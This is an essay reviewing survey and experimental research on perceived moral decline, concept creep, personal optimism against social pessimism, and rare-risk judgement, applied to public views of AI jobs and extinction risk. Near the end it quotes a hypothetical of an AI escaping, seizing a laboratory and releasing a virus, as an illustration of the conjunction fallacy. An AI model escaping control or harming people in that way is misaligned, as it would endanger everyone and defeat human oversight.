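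People may make the opposite error about crime. Scott Alexander notes in *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* that Americans are about as likely now as in the 1960s to say there is somewhere within a mile of home where they would be afraid to walk alone at night (37 per cent now, 34 per cent then), although the violent crime rate rose to about two and a half times its earlier level over the same period. But he adds that many people responded to rising crime by moving to the suburbs, so they may have judged their own neighbourhoods correctly.

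### The belief in moral decline

Mastroianni and Gilbert made the most thorough study of declinism. They searched the archives of the big polling organisations for questions about whether other people's morality had changed, and found 177 that had been put to some 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 per cent of the questions, a majority said that morality had got worse. The share of people who said so did not change significantly over the seventy years. Another 58 questions covered 59 other countries between 1996 and 2007, and a majority reported decline on 86 per cent of those.

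These people reported more decline over longer periods, as they should if they thought it was continuous. They also recognised some progress rather than simply condemning everything: 59 per cent said that the treatment of African Americans had improved, and 51 per cent said the same about people with physical disabilities.

Because old polls use vague phrases such as "moral values", Mastroianni and Gilbert also ran their own surveys, which asked Americans how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were in different years. On a seven-point scale, 698 respondents rated people in 2000 at 4.91 on average, people in 2010 at 4.76, and people in 2020 at 4.39. Liberals and conservatives both saw a decline, but conservatives saw a larger one. Older people reported a larger total decline than younger people only because they were looking back over more years, and the decline per year was about the same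 for both. In another survey, people attributed the decline both to individuals getting worse as they aged and to younger generations being worse than the ones they replaced.

To test whether morality had really declined, Mastroianni and Gilbert used poll questions that ask only about the present, such as "Were you treated with respect all day yesterday?" and whether the respondent has let a stranger go ahead in a queue in the past year. If people had grown steadily less kind, the answers should have worsened from one decade to the next. They collected 107 such questions that pollsters had asked at least twice, ten or more years apart. About 4.5 million Americans answered them between 1965 and 2020. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variation in answers. Results from other countries were similar.

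"The Illusion of Moral Decline" suggests that two biases together make people think morality is declining. People hear more about strangers behaving badly than behaving well, which makes the present look bad. Bad memories also fade faster than good ones, which makes the past look better than it was.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose a woman hears about 6 kind acts by strangers and 10 cruel ones this year, and judges the year by subtracting the cruel acts from the kind ones, which gives -4. She heard about the same numbers twenty years ago, but has since forgotten half of the kind acts and 60 per cent of the cruel ones. She now remembers 3 and 4, which gives -1, so strangers seem to have got worse although nothing has changed. Among her friends, she sees 10 kind acts and 5 unkind ones every year, for a score of +5. Forgetting at the same rates, she remembers 5 and 2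 from twenty years ago, for a score of +3, so her friends seem to have improved.

Mastroianni and Gilbert found this difference when they asked 283 people about the years from 2005 to 2020. On average, participants thought people in general had become worse, but the individuals they knew throughout that time had become better. In this simple model, however, friends would seem to improve even if good and bad memories faded equally fast, so the result is weak evidence that bad memories fade faster.

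The explanation also predicts that people will see no decline in the years before they were born, because they have no memories of that time. In the last survey, 387 people rated what others were like in five different years.

| Year rated | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 40 years before the participant's birth | 5.05 |
| 20 years before birth | 5.14 |
| Year of birth | 5.13 |
| Year the participant turned 20 | 4.96 |
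| 2021 | 4.27 |

The small differences between the first three ratings could easily be due to chance. After that the ratings fall, so participants thought people had started to get worse around the time the participants were born. Taken literally, these averages mean that people born in 1970 think kindness declined between 1970 and 1990, while people born in 1990 think it held steady in those years. They cannot both be right, though the younger group may not know and so assume that nothing changed. Mastroianni and Gilbert acknowledge that the survey shows only that their mechanism could be at work, not that it causes the illusion.

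### How strong is the case that it is an illusion?

Alexander accepts that people everywhere believe in moral decline but doubts that Mastroianni and Gilbert have shown them to be wrong. Most of the polls about current behaviour cover only about 2000 to 2015, and people who miss the good old days are usually thinking of an earlier time. He found just one poll that goes back to the 1960s, the question about walking alone at night.

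His best objection concerns a question about trust. The share of Americans who think that others can be trusted has fallen from about 45 to about 30 per cent in some fifty years, and Mastroianni and Gilbert class this as a negligible change. Alexander suspected that "variance explained" was making a large effect look small, though he was unsure of the statistics. A short calculation supports him. If the share of people who say yes falls steadily by 15 percentage points, and averages 37.5 per cent over the period, then the year explains

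$$R^2 \approx \frac{0.15^2/12}{0.375 \times 0.625} \approx 0.008$$

or 0.8 per cent of the variation, which is the figure he found listed for this question. The top of the fraction is the variation due to the fall over time, and the bottom is the total variation between individual answers. The result is tiny because people disagree so much within any one year. By this measure, trust in other people can fall by a third without counting as a change. For a question that divides people about evenly, even 0.3 per cent allows a steady rise or fall of about 9 points.

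Alexander also questions what the polls count as morality. He found no polls about sex, marriage, drugs, religion, patriotism or hard work. An American born in 1940 may have learned that decent people go to church, and between 1940 and 2020 church membership fell from 75 to 50 per cent. By that standard, morality has declined. If each generation judges the world by the standards it grew up with, each will see a decline that starts around its own birth, and will not necessarily be mistaken.

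Alexander's explanation fits the old polls about "moral values" well. It fits the newer surveys less well, because they asked about kindness and honesty, which people of every generation claim to admire. Alexander is more sympathetic to the research when it asks about specific traits like these. He also argues that his explanation accounts for the slightly lower rating participants gave to people who lived forty years before the participant's birth, but that is one of the differences that could be due to chance.

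He admits to a general suspicion of studies that find ordinary people wrong about their most basic beliefs. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026), by the psychologist Jan-Erik Lönnqvist, gives some reason for this suspicion. Lönnqvist found that three popular social psychology textbooks gave about four times as many pages to unflattering subjects, such as prejudice and aggression, as to helping and cooperation. He argues that journals, teachers and the media all favour findings that make people look bad. If so, they would favour both the finding that people wrongly think the worst of each other and the finding that people are foolishly optimistic.

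Mastroianni and Gilbert have firmly established that people believe morality is declining. This belief is probably wrong about everyday kindness since about 2000. Over longer periods, there are too few polls to settle the question, and the figures on trust suggest that people may be partly right.

### When a problem becomes rarer

People may also miss an improvement because their idea of what counts as a problem changes. To test this, Levari and colleagues showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours that ranged from very purple to very blue. The students had to say whether each dot was blue. At first, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students that share stayed the same, but for the others it gradually fell to 6 per cent. By the end, the second group were calling some dots blue that they had not called blue at the start.

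The effect persisted when the researchers told students that blue dots would become less common, when they asked students to be consistent, and when they promised $10 to the five most consistent. A sudden drop in the number of blue dots had the same effect as a gradual one.

The researchers then replaced the dots with 800 computer-generated faces that ranged from harmless to threatening, and asked 48 students whether each person was a threat. As the threatening faces became rarer, students began to see threats in faces they had earlier judged harmless. In a third version, 84 students decided whether to allow proposed scientific experiments. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones, such as a plan to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them the plant relieves itching.

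These were small groups of students at one university, but the pattern was the same each time. One explanation is that people judge each case against others they have seen recently. The effect may also depend on what is being judged, since later studies found it in judgments of women's body size but not men's, according to Albrecht and Spektor in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*.

Levari's team propose that widening concepts are one source of the belief that the world is getting worse. That goes a little further than their results. Suppose assaults in a town fall from 100 a year to 40, while residents start to count 30 shoving matches as assaults. They will think assaults have fallen from 100 to 70, so they will underrate the improvement but still see one. They would have to count more than 60 borderline cases to believe that assaults had risen.

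The effect also works in reverse. When the researchers made blue dots more common, students became stricter about what they called blue. If people judge dangers the same way, concept change will make them complacent about growing problems, because they stop counting the milder cases, as well as pessimistic about shrinking ones.

The effect also depends on whether people find out that they were wrong. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment online with 51 people, who each did it once with feedback after every answer and once without. As blue dots became rare, people called more of the doubtful dots blue when they got no feedback, and fewer when they did. Lyu's team suggest that people who get feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, and become more cautious about calling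 a dot blue.

In that respect, people who get feedback behave sensibly. A blurred shape on an airport X-ray might be twice as likely to appear if the bag contains a knife as if it doesn't. If half of all bags contain knives, the chance that this one does is 67 per cent. If only 2 in 100 do, it is about 4 per cent. In the second case, a screener who wants to be right as often as possible should let the bag through, but will then miss a larger share of the knives. When researchers cut the proportion of bags with weapons from 50 to 2 per cent in a simulated screening task, participants missed a considerably larger share of the weapons.

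### From the present to the future

These experiments measured what people click on, how they rate other people past and present, and what they call blue or threatening. None measured how likely people thought a future disaster was. Whether the errors carry over to forecasts depends on how people make those forecasts.

Errors about the past affect forecasts most directly when people use past frequencies to predict the future. A man who thinks burglary in his town has doubled from 4 to 8 per cent of homes a year, when it has halved to 2, will put next year's risk at four times the right figure. Someone who predicts a famine, as the biologist Paul Ehrlich did, can make the same kind of mistake about past harvests. People can't make this mistake about a catastrophe without precedent, because it has no past frequency.

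General pessimism could still raise people's estimates of every danger, but Mastroianni and Gilbert's results count against such pessimism. Their participants recognised progress on race and disability, thought that the people they knew were getting better, and saw no decline before their own birth. People who believe that strangers are becoming less decent might still expect more wars, or expect governments to cooperate badly in a crisis, but the surveys did not cover either expectation.

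The experiments on rare targets suggest that different people may err in different directions. Members of the public who hear repeated warnings and see nothing happen get some feedback, and may become slower to recognise a real threat. An analyst whose job is to look for dangers, and who seldom learns which were real, is more like Levari's students and may start to flag milder dangers. This is only an analogy, since judging a dot that appears for half a second is very different from judging the risk of a pandemic.

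## Why are people hopeful about themselves and gloomy about society?

Many people who expect their own lives to go well are gloomy about the world. In April and May 2026, interviewers for the European Parliament's Eurobarometer survey asked 26,421 people across the EU about the future. Seventy-six per cent were optimistic about themselves and their families, according to Telex's *Hungarians most optimistic about future among EU nations* (2026), while 58 per cent were pessimistic about the world, according to Europe Direct's *EU-wide survey* (2026). The two shares add up to 134 per cent, so at least 34 per cent gave both answers.

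Eurobarometer is useful here because its respondents answer the same question about each level. In *Eurobarometer Autumn 2025 Survey*, Tsoulou Malakoudi, Alpoegger and colleagues (2026) describe the previous round, in which 26,453 people chose one of four answers, from "very optimistic" to "very pessimistic".

| Share optimistic about the future of | November 2025 | April–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
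| Themselves and their family | 76% | 76% |
| Their country | 57% | 59% |
| The EU | 57% | 59% |
| The world | 44% | 38% |

Optimism about the world fell by six points in about five months, while people's hopes for themselves did not move.

Some Americans show a much larger gap. In Gallup polling from January 2026, 80 per cent of Democrats were satisfied with their personal lives and 3 per cent with the way things were going in the United States. But Brookings' *Historic polarization and historic lows in satisfaction with government, quality of life* also shows that satisfaction with the country depends heavily on whose party holds the White House. Because these answers partly reflect opinions of the president and concern the present, they are weak evidence about what people expect.

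People's optimism about themselves also depends on the question. In the same Eurobarometer round where 76 per cent were optimistic about themselves, 29 per cent expected their standard of living to fall and only 18 per cent expected it to rise. People who say they are optimistic may mean little more than that they expect to manage. Personal hope is also not always stable. Gallup found that Americans' ratings of their own future lives dropped by 3.5 points between 2024 and 2025.

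### When the gap is a mistake

In *Many people are individually optimistic but think the world is falling apart*, Ritchie collects paired surveys on many subjects. Eighty-five per cent of French respondents said 2025 was a bad year for France, but only 45 per cent said it was bad for them and their families. People were also more likely to call the year bad for their country than for themselves and their families in all of the other 29 countries surveyed except Singapore. In the United States, 49 per cent called crime a very or extremely serious problem nationally, while 12 per cent said the same about their own area.

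These people could all be right. If crime is serious in one neighbourhood out of eight, residents of the other seven can truthfully say that it is a serious problem for the country but not for them. Some of the gap can also come from which answers are counted as positive. Ritchie notes that one comparison, based on US Federal Reserve data, counts people who say they are "doing okay" as positive about their own finances, but counts only "good" or "excellent" as positive about the economy.

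Happiness is a better test, because researchers can compare what people guess about their compatriots with what those compatriots report. South Koreans guessed on average that 25 per cent of their fellow citizens would call themselves happy, and about 90 per cent did. People underestimated their compatriots' reported happiness in every country surveyed. Some respondents may have exaggerated how happy they were, but exaggeration would have to be very widespread to account for a gap of 65 points.

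### Four explanations

The most common explanation is that people know their own lives from experience but learn about the country from the news, which mostly reports what has gone wrong. Our World in Data's *Optimism and Pessimism* (2018) offers some support. In Eurobarometer surveys from 1995 to 2015, about 60 per cent of people expected their job situation to stay the same and about 20 per cent expected it to improve, and these shares barely changed. Their expectations for the national economy varied far more and worsened in recessions. But most workers keep their jobs in a recession, so their steady expectations about their own jobs may be accurate.

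The same page reports a survey of 26,489 people in 28 countries, which tested their knowledge of trends such as child mortality and asked what they expected over the next fifteen years. Only 17 per cent of those who got every answer wrong expected living conditions around the world to improve, whereas 62 per cent of the best informed did, according to Ritchie. However, the correct answers on poverty and child mortality were also the optimistic ones, so someone who knew nothing but always guessed "better" would have looked both well informed and optimistic. The survey therefore doesn't establish that knowing the facts makes people hopeful.

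Another explanation is that people have more control over their own lives than over their country. The psychologist Martin Seligman links optimism to the sense that one can affect what happens. In a British survey that Ritchie cites, 72 per cent disagreed that they could influence decisions affecting the whole country, compared with 56 per cent for their local area.

Control and direct experience are hard to separate because both decrease with distance. Each explanation predicts that people will be most hopeful about themselves, less so about their country and least about the world, which is what Eurobarometer finds. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask about things that people know well but can't influence, such as an inherited illness in the family. If hope comes from control, people should be no more hopeful about their own family's illness than about a stranger's, whereas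 familiarity should still make a difference if hope comes from experience.

People may also believe what they would like to be true about themselves. If so, they should rate their own risks lower than other people's even when they have the same information about both and no control over either. In Harris and colleagues' contaminated hospital bed study, which met those conditions, people rated the danger to themselves no lower than the danger to somebody else. Ritchie points out that wishful thinking also can't easily explain why people underestimate other people's happiness. The best evidence for wishful thinking is Garrett and Sharot's finding that people favour good news about their own risks in a way that their earlier beliefs don't explain. They did not find this for risks to the population.

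The survey question may also produce some of the gloom. The behavioural scientist Paul Dolan suggests that people seldom think about the state of the nation, so they make up an answer on the spot based on recent events. They may also infer from being asked that something is wrong. If Dolan is right, the gap should shrink when people have time to think or when the question comes with relevant figures.

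My reading of this evidence must be cautious, because most of it comes from surveys that nobody designed to separate the explanations.

### AI and one's own job

Polls about AI show the same pattern. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 American adults in March, 800 of whom had jobs. Seventy per cent of the adults thought advances in AI were likely to reduce the number of job opportunities for people, while 30 per cent of the workers were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete. A year earlier the figures were 56 and 21 per cent, so the gap had widened from 35 points to 40.

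Again, this doesn't show that anybody is mistaken. If AI eliminates one job in ten, everyone who predicted fewer jobs will be right, and so will the nine workers in ten who weren't worried about their own. A pollster could test for error by asking workers what share of existing jobs AI will eliminate within five years, and how likely it is to eliminate theirs. If their answers averaged 20 per cent to the first question and 8 per cent to the second, the workers could not all be right, for the same reason that Weinstein's students could not.

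The size of the gap depends on which answers one compares. Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026) covered 1,533 Americans in June who were working or available for work. Sixty-seven per cent said that AI would make the worker experience worse across the economy, by eliminating jobs and adding pressure, while only 6 per cent of those with jobs said that it would replace their own, a gap of 61 points. But another 24 per cent of those with jobs expected AI to make their job harder or less satisfying without replacing it. Counting them, 30 per cent expected AI to harm them at work, and the gap falls to 37 points.

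The question about people's own jobs also let them answer that AI would have no effect, and 34 per cent did. The question about the economy offered only "improve" and "make worse". Among people who expected some effect, 47 per cent thought it would be bad for their own job and 69 per cent thought it would be bad for workers in general, leaving a gap of 22 points. The real gap may be larger, since some of the people who said AI would not affect their job may be the most complacent.

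Other polls cover different periods. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June, and 71 per cent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Gallup found that 79 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade. In a separate Gallup survey, 18 per cent of employees thought it very or somewhat likely that AI or automation would eliminate their own job within five years. The extra five years in the first Gallup question explain some of the difference between 79 and 18 per cent.

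People are not always hopeful about how AI will affect them personally. In the Quinnipiac poll, 55 per cent thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 45 per cent thought it would do more harm than good in health care.

So far, the workers who expect to keep their jobs have mostly been right. In *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now*, the sociologist Dixon (2026) reports a July and August survey of 1,250 American workers. About 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. But the survey covered only people with jobs, so it missed anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another.

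If people fear AI because they know it only from the news, those who use it most should fear it least, but the evidence is mixed. Young and Mendez report in *What workers are saying about AI* that people who use AI at work are more positive about its effect on their own line of work. Yet Makridis reports in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* that frequent users are more than twice as likely as occasional users to fear that their job will disappear within five years. Frequent users may have learned from experience what AI can do to their job, or they may work in the jobs most exposed to it.

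### A catastrophe that nobody escapes

People can expect AI to destroy jobs and still expect to keep their own, because some workers will lose out and others won't. Human extinction leaves no such room, so a respondent's answers about any given period have to satisfy

$$P(\text{AI kills you}) \ge P(\text{AI kills everyone}) \times P(\text{you are still alive when it does})$$

A healthy woman of 40 who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 per cent must put her own chance of being killed by AI at nearly 10 per cent or more, since AI might also kill her and spare others. If she says 3 per cent, she contradicts her first estimate. A man of 95 could consistently give both answers, because he will probably die of something else first.

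Surveys about ordinary life don't predict how people will judge the risk of extinction. People may be too gloomy if they treat it as a question about society, or too hopeful if they treat it as a question about themselves. The gap between personal optimism and social pessimism is therefore not enough for a sceptic to dismiss fear of extinction as the usual gloom about the world, or for a worried person to dismiss calm as the usual hopefulness about oneself.

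The explanations differ on whether the gap between personal and societal outlooks should appear for extinction. Nobody has first-hand experience of extinction, and hardly anyone has control over it, so if experience or control produces the gap, people should estimate about the same risk for themselves as for humanity. Unequal exposure to the risk can't produce a gap either, because everyone shares this one. Wishful thinking about themselves could still lead people to rate their own death in such a catastrophe as less likely than humanity's extinction.

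The wording could also affect answers in other ways. "Will AI kill you?" may make a respondent think of her health and plans, which would lower her estimate. The horror of the idea may instead raise it, as terrible consequences did in one of Harris and colleagues' experiments. "Will AI kill everyone?" may bring to mind headlines and films, but a respondent who pictures even a few survivors should say no. A question about humanity that gives no date also includes centuries after the respondent's death.

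In its survey on AI and extinction, YouGov asked about humanity. Quinnipiac, Ipsos, Pew and Gallup asked their paired questions about jobs, so their polls can't show how many people would have called their own death likely if asked about that instead.

A pollster could measure this gap by asking a random half of respondents for the chance that AI will kill everyone by 2036, and the other half for the chance that it will kill them personally by then. The pollster could also ask a separate group, without mentioning AI, how likely they are to be alive in 2036. If people put the chance of extinction at 15 per cent on average, consistent answers would imply an average chance of survival of no more than 85 per cent. An average of 95 per cent would suggest that people who call extinction likely do not take that belief into account when planning their own lives.

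## Do people overrate or underrate rare disasters?

Catastrophes are rare, and people sometimes exaggerate small probabilities and sometimes neglect them entirely, as the American Economic Association (2016) notes in an article on flood insurance. Which error they make seems to depend largely on how they learned about the danger.

Causes of death are a good test because official statistics show how many people die of each. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues told students at the University of Oregon that about 50,000 Americans died in motor vehicle accidents each year, then asked them to estimate the annual deaths from 40 other causes. The averages below are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very large guesses.

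| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
| Floods | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

The students greatly overestimated the rare causes of death and underestimated the common ones. They also gave higher figures for dramatic causes than for quiet ones that were about equally common. They thought floods killed more people than asthma, when asthma killed nine times as many. But they did not overestimate every dramatic cause. They put homicide at less than half its true level, so they overrated it only in comparison with undramatic causes such as diabetes.

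The size of these errors depended on the figure that students heard first. A second group was told that 1,000 people a year died by electrocution, and it gave lower estimates than the first group for 34 of the 41 causes. Freezing and exposure killed 334 people a year, which the first group overestimated at 468 on average and the second underestimated at 211.

### What random error can explain

Random mistakes can produce much of the apparent bias in the students' estimates. Mistakes about the rarest causes are mostly overestimates because there is little room to guess lower, as with the rare diseases in Harris and Hahn's argument. If people confuse the most common cause with another on the list, they underestimate it.

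Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, set out the general argument, which is a case of regression toward the mean. Let $x$ be how far a cause's true death toll lies above or below the average cause, and $Y$ how far people's estimate lies above or below the average estimate. If the estimates are as spread out as the true figures, and the correlation between them is $\rho$, then on average

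$$E(Y \mid X = x) = \rho x$$

Because death tolls vary so much, it makes sense to measure these distances in powers of ten. Say the average cause kills 1,000 people a year, the average estimate is also 1,000, and the correlation is 0.7. A cause that kills 10 people is two powers of ten below average, but people will estimate it at only 1.4 powers below, or about 40 deaths. They will estimate that a cause that kills 100,000 kills about 25,000.

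The formula also works in the other direction. If we start from the causes that people think kill 10, the true figure will average about 40, so people have underrated them. Hertwig and colleagues found this reversal in estimates they collected in Germany. People seemed to overrate rare risks when the analysis started from the true frequencies, but to underrate the risks they thought were rare when it started from their estimates.

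Lichtenstein's result starts from a danger's true frequency, but with a new danger we have only people's estimates. The result therefore doesn't show that people who fear an unlikely catastrophe are overrating it. If anything, regression to the mean suggests that dangers people consider very unlikely are on average somewhat likelier than they think, and that dangers they consider very likely are less likely. Even this applies only to a danger that resembles the ones in the study.

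Random error doesn't fully explain the pattern. Guesses scattered evenly around the right answer would be right on average, so the errors must pull estimates toward the middle. If regression explained everything, the pattern and its reversal would also be perfectly symmetrical, but Hertwig and colleagues found that they were not. Even so, the researchers point out that someone unsure of a figure may be wise to move it toward the average.

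### Reading about a risk and sampling it

People usually learn about ordinary risks by living with them. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested whether this matters in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. They gave 100 students in Haifa the same gambles in one of two forms. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others could press two buttons as often as they liked to see what each paid, before choosing one to play for real money.

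In one gamble, which resembled a decision about insurance, students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. Of the 25 who read the odds, 64 per cent chose the certain loss, compared with 28 per cent of the 25 who had pressed the buttons. When the rare outcome was a gain, readers took more risk than the others. Offered a 2.5 per cent chance of 32 points or a 25 per cent chance of 3, 64 per cent of readers chose the 32-point gamble, compared with 12 per cent of those who had pressed the buttons. In both cases the rare event had more influence on people who read the odds.

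The main reason is that people don't sample enough. The students typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in total, or roughly seven times each. Averaged across the gambles, 78 per cent of them saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. The arithmetic is similar for anyone who relies on a short experience. If an event has a probability of 1 in 100, the chance that it is absent from 20 draws is

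$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

Out of 1,000 people who each make 20 draws, about 818 will never see the event and may conclude that it doesn't happen. About 165 will see it once and might put its probability at 5 per cent. The remaining 17 will see it at least twice. As with Harris and Hahn's undersampled surveys, the errors cancel out on average, but each person has only one sample, and most will think the event is rarer than it is. A person needs 69 draws to have an even chance of seeing it.

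In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig combined more than 70,000 such choices by over 6,000 people. They found that the gap was robust and that small samples were its largest cause, though some of it remained even when people had seen the rare event about as often as its probability predicted. The size of the gap also depended on the kind of gamble.

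Experience can also override a description that people have read. When people choose repeatedly between losing 1 for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, they prefer the certain loss at first. After fewer than five rounds with feedback, they prefer the gamble. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) calls the underweighting of rare events one of the most robust findings about decisions from experience.

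"Overweighting" and "underweighting" in these experiments describe choices rather than beliefs, and people with the same belief about a risk can differ in how much risk they will accept. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a vaccine that causes seizures in about 1 child in 14,000. A parent reads this figure on a website. The doctor also knows it, but a doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has about a 93 per cent chance of never having seen a seizure. The two may disagree about whether to vaccinate the child even though both accept the figure.

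### Dread and publicity

Lichtenstein's team attributed the high estimates for dramatic deaths to availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. News reports cover many murders and few deaths from diabetes. Explaining availability to people did not help them correct their estimates. When the researchers asked students to revise earlier wrong answers, 54 per cent of the new answers were closer to the truth in a group that had heard the explanation, against 52 per cent in a group that had not.

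People may rely on better evidence than the news, however. In the German research, the number of deaths that people could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances predicted their judgments well. These recalled deaths also matched the real figures fairly well. For the list of causes that Lichtenstein's team used, the correlation was 0.87, compared with 0.43 for the number of mentions in print. People have this kind of evidence about heart disease, but not about a global catastrophe that has never happened.

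The psychologist Paul Slovic, a co-author of *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, later studied why some dangers frighten people more than their death tolls seem to warrant. He found that dread and unfamiliarity both matter. People feel the most dread about dangers that are uncontrollable, fatal and able to kill many at once. Dangers are most unfamiliar when they are new, invisible or poorly understood by science. Nuclear power has both characteristics, and when Slovic and others asked people to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies, students and League of Women Voters members put it first, while experts rated it much lower.

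The students gave nuclear power a high risk rating even though they expected it to cause fewer deaths in an average year than anything else on the list. They also thought that a disastrous year could be far worse, and their rating reflected the possible size of a disaster and how they felt about it. A poll of how "risky" or "worrying" people find a technology therefore can't show whether they overrate the probability of a disaster.

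### Insurance after a flood

Insurance records show how people respond to a real danger over many years. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, studied flood insurance purchases across the United States, where the government sets the price and does not raise it for homes that have flooded. In communities hit by a large flood, the share of homes with insurance rose by up to 9 per cent (from 100 insured homes to about 109, for example). The effect then faded and after nine years was no longer statistically detectable. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance?* (2014) found the same temporary rise in Georgia between 1978 and 2010.

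A new flood should not change an informed homeowner's estimate of the risk much. Suppose the records show two floods in 50 years, and the true chance is 4 per cent a year. Someone who uses all the records will raise their estimate to about 6 per cent after another flood. Someone who considers only the last ten years, with no floods, will start at zero, jump to 10 per cent, and return to zero a decade later. This person underrates the danger before the flood and overrates it afterwards.

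Homeowners in the real data behave a little like this person. In an article for a general audience, Gallagher (2014) notes that homeowners discount old floods even though they have detailed maps summarising the risk. Individual homeowners may not be forgetting, though, because the insurance records cover whole communities, and some of the people who lived through a flood will have moved away. The effect faded faster in communities with growing populations, which suggests that newcomers account for some of the decline.

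Publicity affected purchases as well. Communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with a flooded community increased their insurance by about a third as much as the flooded community did. The increase did not depend on their distance from the flood or on whether the two places had similar flood histories. People seem to have responded to seeing a flood on the news without considering how relevant it was to their own risk.

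Homeowners responded most strongly soon after a flood, which laboratory experiments don't predict well. When people make many choices in a row in these experiments, they seem to become less sensitive to a rare event for the first few rounds after it happens, and most sensitive 12 to 15 rounds later.

Few people buy flood insurance voluntarily, though more do after a flood. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, which the economist Howard Kunreuther worked on, treats this low demand as a common failure to protect against rare catastrophes. Low demand alone does not prove that people underrate floods, because the insurance costs 30 to 40 per cent more than the expected damage. For a 1 per cent chance of losing $100,000, the expected loss is $1,000 and the premium would be $1,300 to $1,400. A homeowner who judges the risk correctly but is willing to gamble might decline. The rise in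 demand after a flood is better evidence of error, since neither the price nor the danger has changed much.

### What people do when disaster comes

Normalcy bias has two easily confused meanings. *Normalcy bias*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry, defines it as refusing to plan for, or react to, a disaster that has never happened before. Disaster researchers more often use the term to mean that people are slow to believe a warning when the danger is already close.

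There is good evidence that people delay evacuating. The sociologist Thomas Drabek found in 2001 that most people who are told to leave before a disaster check with at least four sources first, which researchers call "milling". At least 70 per cent of survivors of the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center spoke with others before they left.

Delay can be fatal, but it is weak evidence that people underestimate danger, since someone who judges the risk correctly may still check before leaving, particularly after several false alarms. Staying after confirming the danger, when leaving would have been easy, would be better evidence of normalcy bias. When Hurricane Katrina approached New Orleans in 2005, thousands stayed, but by most estimates at least four in five residents left. Many of those who stayed had no car or nowhere to go, so their staying doesn't show that they disbelieved the warnings.

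Panic seems to be much rarer in real disasters than in films. People mostly act sensibly given what they know, and researchers associate panic with immediate danger and a closing escape route. This counts against the idea that people usually overreact to a warning, but it doesn't show that they rate the danger correctly, because a calm crowd may not have noticed it.

Popular articles often put a number on normalcy bias. The Survival Mom's *Normalcy Bias* says that "research estimates that 80% of people" experience it during a real disaster. The usual citation for this figure is a 2013 Gizmodo article by Esther Inglis-Arkell, which summarizes other people's work for a general audience and includes no original count. To justify the figure, a researcher would have to decide who counts as showing the bias, then observe a representative group of people in many disasters. The 70% figure from the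 World Trade Center has a clearer meaning, but it counts people who talked before leaving, and some may have talked because they were alarmed. The evidence supports the claim that delay is common, but not the claim that 80% of people are in denial.

### From floods to extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, made the first full attempt to apply this research to human extinction in his 2008 chapter *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks*. He argued that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because nobody has experienced it, and that experience of small hazards makes people assume larger ones won't happen. *Normalcy bias* makes the same argument using the example of a town that prevents its regular small floods and then builds on the flood plain, where a rare large flood will do far more damage.

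Yudkowsky also described an error that makes people overrate disasters. A detailed story often seems more likely than a vague one, although each added detail can only make it less likely. "An AI escapes, takes over a laboratory and releases a virus that kills everyone" can't be more probable than "an AI kills everyone", but it may feel more probable because it is easier to picture. The chapter also discussed how people judge severity, citing a survey in which people said they would pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People who respond this weakly to numbers may not care much more about the death of everyone than about the death of millions, however likely they think each is.

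If people underrate dangers they have never experienced, they will underrate real and imaginary ones alike. Nobody has experienced extinction by AI, but nobody has experienced any of the imaginary ways the world might end either, so this bias doesn't help us judge whether the danger from AI is real.

People know about AI catastrophe only from descriptions, and in the experiments, people who learned about a rare event from a description gave it too much weight in their choices. But the descriptions in the experiments stated the true probability, whereas published estimates of the risk from AI range from almost nothing to more than 10 per cent. A reader may ignore them all or remember only the most frightening. An AI catastrophe would also be uncontrollable, new and fatal to everyone, which are the characteristics Slovic found people fear most.

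Fiction makes an AI catastrophe easy to imagine, which should raise people's estimates of its likelihood, according to the availability account. But it could also lower them, because a person who has seen killer robots only in films may dismiss the idea as fiction, like vampires. The experiments on causes of death don't show which effect is stronger, because every cause on the list was real and nearly all had killed someone recently.

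Meanwhile, each helpful answer from a chatbot is like a button press that pays a small sum and does no harm. In the laboratory, a handful of such results was enough to make people prefer a risk they had at first avoided. But the catastrophe Yudkowsky feared would come from systems much more capable than any the public has used, so people learn very little about that risk even from long use of current chatbots.

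This difference in experience might explain some of the disagreement about AI. A person who mainly reads arguments about future systems is like the parent with the vaccine leaflet, and a person who uses today's systems all day is more like the doctor. They could disagree about precautions even if they accepted the same probability. The analogy fails in one respect, because the doctor has given the vaccine that the parent is worried about, but nobody has used the future AI systems.

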